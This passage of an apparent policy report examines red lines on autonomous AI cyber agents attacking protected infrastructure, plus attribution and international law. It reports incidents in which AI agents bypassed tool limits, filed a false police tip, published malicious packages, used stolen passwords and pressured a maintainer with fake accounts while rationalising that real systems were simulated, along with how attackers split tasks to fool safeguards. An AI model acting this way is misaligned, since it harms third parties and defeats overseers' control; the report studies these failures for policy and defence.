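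The service could save time by sending the officer only the doubtful cases. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) proposes this for authorised security tests, in which agents can leave the agreed scope by following a redirect or an address lookup. A separate program would estimate the probability that each newly discovered system is in scope, and refer uncertain cases, such as a score of 0.55, to a person. That person could catch errors in the uncertain cases, but would not see a hospital's rented server if the program gave it a high probability of being an ordinary business machine.

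### Agents that went beyond their limits

An agent also has to respect the limit once it recognises a protected system. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four ways in which Claude models failed to do so on real websites:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form that they should not have submitted;
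- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on the tool that fetches web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department it might have information about a homicide. A language model can presumably tell what a police form for homicide tips is for, so better recognition would probably not have prevented this. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

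These incidents are weak evidence about military or intelligence operations because they occurred in evaluations and internal use, nobody had ordered an attack on a government, and Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. The company withheld the organisations' names and many details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It published examples but no rate, so readers can't estimate how often an agent would stray into a water utility's systems. The incidents do show that models sometimes get around a restriction when they should have stopped.

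The incidents that Anthropic reported in September were more serious and closer to a cyber operation. In one, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from an exercise network. It had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database. The instructions in these exercises did not specify which systems were in bounds, so the model did not violate an explicit target list. But it repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real.

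Anthropic then showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to copies of Mythos 5 that had not been working on the task. They were much more likely to interpret it as a sign of a real system. This suggests that the program that identifies targets should be separate from the agent tasked with reaching them, and should not be given the goal.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026, when it tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says the incident caused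 no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined how the model had identified its target. The model often inferred that the project's maintainer was a planted character because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. It also treated routine address lookups as proof that the maintainer was part of the exercise. All the invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue.

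In a simulated rerun, the researchers added up to 16 statements to the model's working notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. When asked directly, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked in every run. When the notes also included an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. This is a worse failure for a target-based red line than misidentifying the target, because a more accurate classifier would not fix it.

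Mythos 5 may be an unusually bad case. Across 100 other simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, while three newer Anthropic models did so in 1 per cent or fewer. The newer models also recognised more often that researchers were testing them, so the improvement may not carry over to real operations.

Models can also break limits that are stated clearly. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 30 security tasks that they could complete only by breaking a stated rule, such as a ban on changing who owns a customer support ticket. Each model kept to the rules in between 34 and 87 per cent of its attempts. The model that did so most often was one of the two weakest, which completed only 12 per cent of the tasks when there were no rules. Skill did not determine the result, however,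 since Claude Opus 4.8 was more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and kept to the rules about twice as often. A formal document listing what was out of bounds worked no better overall than a casual sentence.

These rates probably overstate how often an agent would break the rules in ordinary work, because the tasks offered no legitimate way to succeed. The AI judge that found most of the violations was also too strict. A human expert checked 50 attempts it had flagged and found that 14 were within the rules. All 30 tasks involved web applications, so the results may not apply to the controllers that run pumps and turbines.

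This evidence favours enforcing the list outside the agent. If every command passes through the service's own server, that server can block any addressed to a target off the list, whatever the agent has concluded about the target. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in its September incidents. A monitor that reviewed the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. An officer who sees only the agent's account could make the same mistake. But if the service copies the agent into a foreign network to work without a connection, nothing outside the agent can stop it.

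### Verification, legal review and judgement

Lawyers were slow to examine autonomous cyber agents. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021) describes parallel debates on cyber operations and autonomous weapons, and says diplomats in the weapons talks avoided the idea of an autonomous cyber weapon. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons also excluded cyber capabilities, because its drafters were short of time and the subject was already complicated. The directive still excludes them, according to *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper from the Australian Army's research centre.

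In war, Additional Protocol I requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The duty falls on people, so a commander cannot rely only on the agent not having flagged the target. The commander would at least need to know how often the agent is wrong and on what kinds of system. Verification can also become outdated, because cloud providers move data between machines.

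What counts as "feasible" is open to dispute. A commander might argue that an agent working in seconds has no time for a second check. That argument is weak if the commander chose the speed, but stronger if the agent is defending a network against an attack already under way.

The Protocol also requires states to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The scope of this duty is uncertain. Liivoja and Väljataga note that even Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, counts as a weapon only under some definitions. A service could skip the review by describing its agent as an espionage tool, even though the same agent could switch off a pump.

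A review designed for missiles is also poorly suited to an AI agent, because the agent's behaviour depends on its model, tools and instructions together. Caldwell and colleagues stress that their scores describe a model inside a particular set of controls, not the model alone. A service that replaced the model after the review would be using a system its lawyers had never assessed. It should at least repeat the target-recognition tests after every such change.

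The main dispute is whether software can make the judgements that the law requires. Human rights organisations that want to ban lethal autonomous weapons argue that machines lack the human judgement needed to apply the rules of war, such as the rule against excessive civilian harm. The Australian Army paper replies that an autonomous cyber capability is a tool, and that people control it in advance by setting its goal and limits. It argues that the effects of an offensive operation are generally foreseeable, so designers can make the capability's use lawful.

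Stuxnet supports that reply up to a point. It found and damaged about 1,000 centrifuges without real-time instructions, but its designers had decided in advance which equipment it should affect. An agent that discovers its targets as it goes more closely resembles the automatic counterattack, or "hack-back", which the same paper treats as much harder to make lawful. Such a system has to make complex legal and factual assessments about a machine its designers had never seen, and an error could escalate a conflict.

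A target-based red line requires less judgement from an agent than the law of targeting does. The agent must decide whether a system belongs to a waterworks, but not whether cutting off a town's water would be excessive. Testers can measure how often it identifies such systems correctly. This advantage shrinks if the drafters protect functions rather than systems, because the agent would then have to forecast the consequences of its actions.

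### Matching the control to the target

Each protected class presents a different recognition problem, so no single control suits them all.

| Protected target | Most suitable control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Forbidden list, with human approval on shared servers | Hospitals are easy to list, but outside companies hold many of their records |
| Waterworks | Permitted list | They are too numerous to list, and many are small and hard to identify |
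| Electricity grids | Permitted list in peacetime, human approval in war | A substation may be a lawful target in war, and a person should decide |
| Payment clearing systems | Forbidden list | There are few of them, and their operators are well known |
| Public core of the internet | Forbidden list, with a ban on disrupting routing or naming | Operators publish a great deal about it, but disruption can spread widely |
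| Nuclear command, control and communications | Permitted list, with human approval for any military network | States keep the details secret, and one mistake could start a nuclear war |

An agent does not know in advance which of these it will meet. The safest combination is to let it act only on systems on a permitted list, block any system that also appears on a forbidden list, and require an officer to approve every addition to the permitted list. Services could relax this for operations that only copy files, where they most value speed and reach and a mistake usually does less harm.

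In the water utility example, analysts would have permitted the agent to access only the engineering company's file servers. The agent would have stopped at the maintenance connection and asked for permission to continue, and an officer who looked up the customer would have refused. The service would have lost nothing, because the design files were on the company's own network.

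## Showing that the line was crossed

Some services will not adopt such controls, and controls sometimes fail. If an agent stops a town's pumps, residents notice within minutes, but investigators can take months to work out that an AI agent did it and which government sent it. An accusing government would have to show five things.

| What the accuser has to show | Main evidence | Who holds it | How soon it appears |
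|---|---|---|---|
| The target was protected | The text of the red line and a description of what the system does | The victim and its government | Hours |
| The operation damaged, impaired or entered the target | An outage, ruined equipment, login records | The victim and its investigators | Minutes for an outage, sometimes years for a hidden intrusion |
| An AI system acted without human approval | The AI provider's records, the agent's log, the pattern of its commands | Mostly the provider and the attacker | Days if the provider is watching, otherwise perhaps never |
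| A state conducted or knowingly supported the operation | Reused servers and tools, intercepted messages, payments | Intelligence agencies and security companies | Usually months |
| No legal justification applied | A claim of self-defence, consent or lawful countermeasures | The accused state | Only if that state admits the operation |

It is easier to show that the victim was protected and suffered harm if the red line is based on targets rather than capabilities. If the target was a waterworks, for example, the accuser can name it, and anyone can check whether the water supply failed. Under a capability-based line, the accuser would have to find out which model the attackers used and what it could do. The advantage shrinks if the line forbids entry as well as disruption, because intruders who disrupt nothing may go unnoticed for years, as the Volt Typhoon hackers did.

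Linking an operation to a state is much slower. After the attack on Polish energy sites, the EU and Britain took six and a half months to name a unit of Russia's security service.

A state that relies on self-defence or a similar legal justification normally has to make the case for it, so the accuser need not refute every possible justification in advance. A government that denies an operation can hardly defend it as lawful at the same time. But under the wording of norm 13(f), the accuser has to name the legal obligation that the operation breached.

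### How to tell that an agent acted alone

Investigators usually start with the attacker's behaviour. A public warning of 5 December 2026, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), lists three common signs of an AI agent: it decides quickly, it rapidly modifies requests that fail, and it uses passwords it has just discovered. ("Super intelligence" is the term that a Trump administration order tells US agencies to use for AI, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.)

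Two of these signs are weak, because ordinary scripts are also fast and NotPetya collected and reused passwords in 2017 without any AI. Intelligent changes to a failed request are better evidence, since a simple script repeats the same attempt or gives up. But even these changes don't show that nobody approved the agent's actions. To the victim, a five-minute pause could mean that an officer was reading an approval request or that the connection was slow.

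The company that runs the model can see much more, because it holds the instructions and the replies. There are several ways to keep it from seeing them, or from knowing whose they are:

- **Running an open model.** An attacker who runs a downloaded model on private computers has no provider. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They’re Happening* (2026) points out that Anthropic caught the 2025 campaign only because it took place on the company's own platform.
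- **Using stolen accounts.** Amazon found hackers stealing the keys to other people's AI accounts and using them to pay for further thefts, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. The provider's records would then point first to the owner of the stolen key.
- **Planting the model in the victim's network.** Just Security describes small AI models that attackers install on a compromised machine, where they make decisions without outside guidance. Investigators might recover such a model, but they would have to find it before it deleted itself.

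Attackers can also fake the evidence. The FBI warns that they alter the labels their software uses to identify itself to a website, and may add reassuring words such as "authorized". A service that deliberately attacked a waterworks could similarly leave traces of a popular criminal tool so that others blame a gang. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) warn in *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, that machine-generated false signals make attribution harder. They mention proposals to give agents cryptographic identities and keep logs that others can audit. These measures would help an innocent government clear itself, but a service planning to cross the line would use an agent without an identity.

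### Forbidding the attack however it is run

Because autonomy is so hard to prove, drafters could leave it out of the red line and forbid attacks on protected infrastructure whether a person or an AI chooses the steps. The accuser would no longer have to prove autonomy, the element for which it is least likely to have evidence. The accused could no longer escape the ban by saying that an officer had approved every command.

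That excuse is unattractive because it amounts to confessing to a deliberate attack on a town's water supply. But a state can avoid choosing between the excuses by denying everything. The accuser may have good evidence that the state was involved and still be unable to show that an agent acted alone.

The broader ban would require states to give up more. In war, an officer could no longer order a lawful attack on a substation that serves an air base. In peacetime, the ban would drop a condition that some governments value, norm 13(f)'s reference to international law.

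A sensible compromise is to change the rule when war begins. In peacetime, the line would forbid disrupting protected targets by any cyber means. In war, it would forbid only autonomous disruption and leave human-directed attacks to the law of armed conflict. Autonomy would still be hard to prove in war, but no one would need to prove it in the many peacetime cases.

In peacetime, the rules that remain specific to AI are duties before and after launch. A state would have to test its agents, restrict them to permitted systems, record who approved each exception, and report any agent that strayed. The foreseeable-risk test would still apply to careless launches. Csernatoni and Pawlak want political approval and documented risk assessments for high-risk deployments, and those documents could later serve as evidence.

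Drafters could use such records to shift part of the burden of proof. Once an accuser had shown that a state's operation disrupted a protected target, the state would have to produce its record of approvals, and if it refused, other governments could infer that it had crossed the line. Intelligence services would resist handing their files to a rival, so the state might instead show the record in confidence to a third country that both sides trusted.

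### The campaign of November 2025

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-documented case of a largely autonomous operation. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed attackers using its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a handful of them. They told the model that they worked for security firms running defensive tests, and split the operation into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, banned the accounts, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it called GTG-1002.

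Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from scanning to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to go further, and the final selection of data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in.

Anthropic inferred the AI's share of the work from the speed, volume and pattern of requests. At the peak, the attackers sent thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several per second. Anthropic's first announcement wrongly put the rate at thousands per second. The company soon corrected it, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* also gives a rate of thousands of actions per second. The difference matters when speed is part of the proof, because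 an ordinary script can easily send several requests per second. Stronger evidence is that far more data went into the model than text came out, which suggests that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining them to a reader.

Critics objected that the report contained no internet addresses, file signatures or other technical traces, so outsiders could neither check the account nor search their own networks for the same attackers. By comparison, the FBI's December warning lists about 100 addresses. The report also doesn't explain why Anthropic blamed China. Some critics suspected marketing, since the company sells the model whose abilities the report describes and recommends AI for defence. The report is not especially flattering, though, as it describes how the attackers fooled the company's safeguards and says that Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did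 not work.

China rejects accusations of this kind for lack of evidence. In August 2026, American prosecutors seized the domains of two hacking platforms and said that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used them against critical infrastructure. Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, replied that the charge "lacks factual evidence", according to Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026). He also accused the United States of hacking China's National Time Service Center and preparing for large-scale sabotage.

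Even if Anthropic's account is entirely correct, the campaign did not breach norm 13(f):

- **Protected target:** partly shown. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe the targets as including critical infrastructure, and the United States counts finance and chemicals as critical sectors. But Anthropic did not name the victims, and the successful break-ins it mentions were at technology companies and government agencies.
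- **Damage, impairment or entry:** only entry. The attackers copied data and created hidden accounts, and Anthropic reported no disruption.
- **No human approval:** shown for most steps, but not for the choice of targets or the main decisions to go further.
- **State involvement:** asserted by one company, without published evidence.
- **No legal justification:** doubtful. International law has no general ban on espionage, so an accuser would have to rely on sovereignty, which states interpret differently.

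Without damage, the case falls outside the norm. A red line that forbade autonomous agents to *enter* protected systems might have covered part of the campaign, if any of the organisations the attackers entered were protected. China's own proposed rule against data theft might also have covered part of it.

### Criminals with the same tools

In 2026, the campaign's scale is much weaker evidence of state involvement than it seemed in 2025. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC said that attackers were combining hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The framework receiving the most attention was Artex, an open-source program that turns almost any language model into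 a hacking agent.

Criminals and states both use Artex. An earlier FBI alert, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), describes thefts for money from South Korean financial institutions that exposed about 67,000 people's personal information. It also describes a break-in at the software company ConnectWise that gave access to more than 2,250 customer accounts. Greig reports that Microsoft blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for the ConnectWise attack. An investigator who finds traces of Artex in a waterworks therefore learns very little about who sent it. The FBI's December warning says that attackers have used AI against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October, but Skinner notes that the bureau identified no group and announced no arrests.

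In Johnson (2026), *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike describes an attack on a health-care organisation in Argentina. The attacker picked the target and asked a model to find a way in, with hardly any further instructions, and the agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. Most drafts would protect the victim's sector, and the agent chose its own steps, but neither fact establishes whether the attacker worked for a state. Johnson adds that hackers increasingly write new software for each attack, so analysts can no longer rely on familiar tools to recognise a group.

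An intrusion may not even have an attacker behind it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. A government that retaliated against a rival for such an intrusion could be punishing it for a company's mistake.

When the accuser can't prove state support, norm 13(c) still lets it ask the state that hosts the attacker's servers to act. The UN experts' 2021 guidance says that the notified state should acknowledge the request, which does not mean accepting the accusation, and make reasonable efforts to help establish what happened. If it lacks the means to stop the attack, it can ask other states or companies for help. The notified state might, for example, order a hosting company to disconnect a server, preserve its records and identify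 the customer. The request has to give exact times because, as the FBI warns, a provider may since have reassigned the attacker's IP address to somebody harmless.

Such requests will rarely stop the first break-in. The FBI reports that some Artex intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. But the requests can help prevent the next break-in, and they put the host state on notice. If the state then does nothing while the group moves from one hospital to another, it has failed to meet norm 13(c), even if nobody can show that it supported the group.

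The International Court of Justice has held a state responsible on this basis before. In 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The court never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The court allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence, since Albania controlled the area, but refused to infer knowledge from that control alone. Likewise, a server's location alone would not show that the host government knew of an attack, but a documented warning to that government would.

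### Who decides that a state is responsible

Governments disagree about who may attribute an attack and how much evidence they must disclose. The United States, Britain and the EU treat attribution as a national decision. Egan, speaking for the State Department in 2016, said that a state has no legal duty to reveal its evidence before responding, and Britain takes a similar view. Publishing the evidence could expose an informant or a tapped line.

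Russia and China demand proof, and the UN experts' 2015 report partly supports them. It says that states should substantiate accusations of wrongful acts, and that tracing an attack to a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state. In November 2026, Britain's NCSC forecast that China would "highly likely" use AI routinely for hacking by 2028. *China expresses grave concern over speculative accusation brought by UK* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, quotes the foreign ministry objecting that Britain had no evidence and calling for new rules at the UN. The objection was reasonable in this instance, since the NCSC had made a forecast and there was no incident to prove.

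Each position suits the states that hold it. Countries with large intelligence services can reach their own conclusions and keep their sources secret. A demand for public proof protects states that attack covertly, because much of the best evidence is classified. A country as small as Kiribati would struggle even to investigate an attack on its cable.

An international body could help such countries. In 2017, Microsoft called for an independent organisation to investigate attacks by states, and the research institute RAND proposed a consortium of technical experts without government members. Some states have asked for a mechanism under the UN. Governments that regard attribution as their own decision are reluctant to hand it over, and any member of the Global Mechanism could block the proposal.

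A body with a narrower task might be easier to accept. When investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons began work in Syria in 2014, they could determine whether someone had used chemical weapons but not who. In 2018, member states voted, over Russia's opposition, to let the organisation name those responsible. A coalition of willing governments could fund a team to establish whether a target was protected, what happened to it and whether an agent seemed to be choosing the steps. The team would need the victim's consent and, for evidence of autonomy, the cooperation of AI companies. Each government would then decide for itself whom to blame.

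Even a well-supported finding depends on governments to act on it. CEPA, a think tank, argues that any agreement on AI and cyber security needs accountability procedures, because China might accept the text without treating it as binding. It adds that countries have so far lacked the political will to impose consequences. Independent findings would at least help smaller states join sanctions without having to trust an American or British intelligence assessment.
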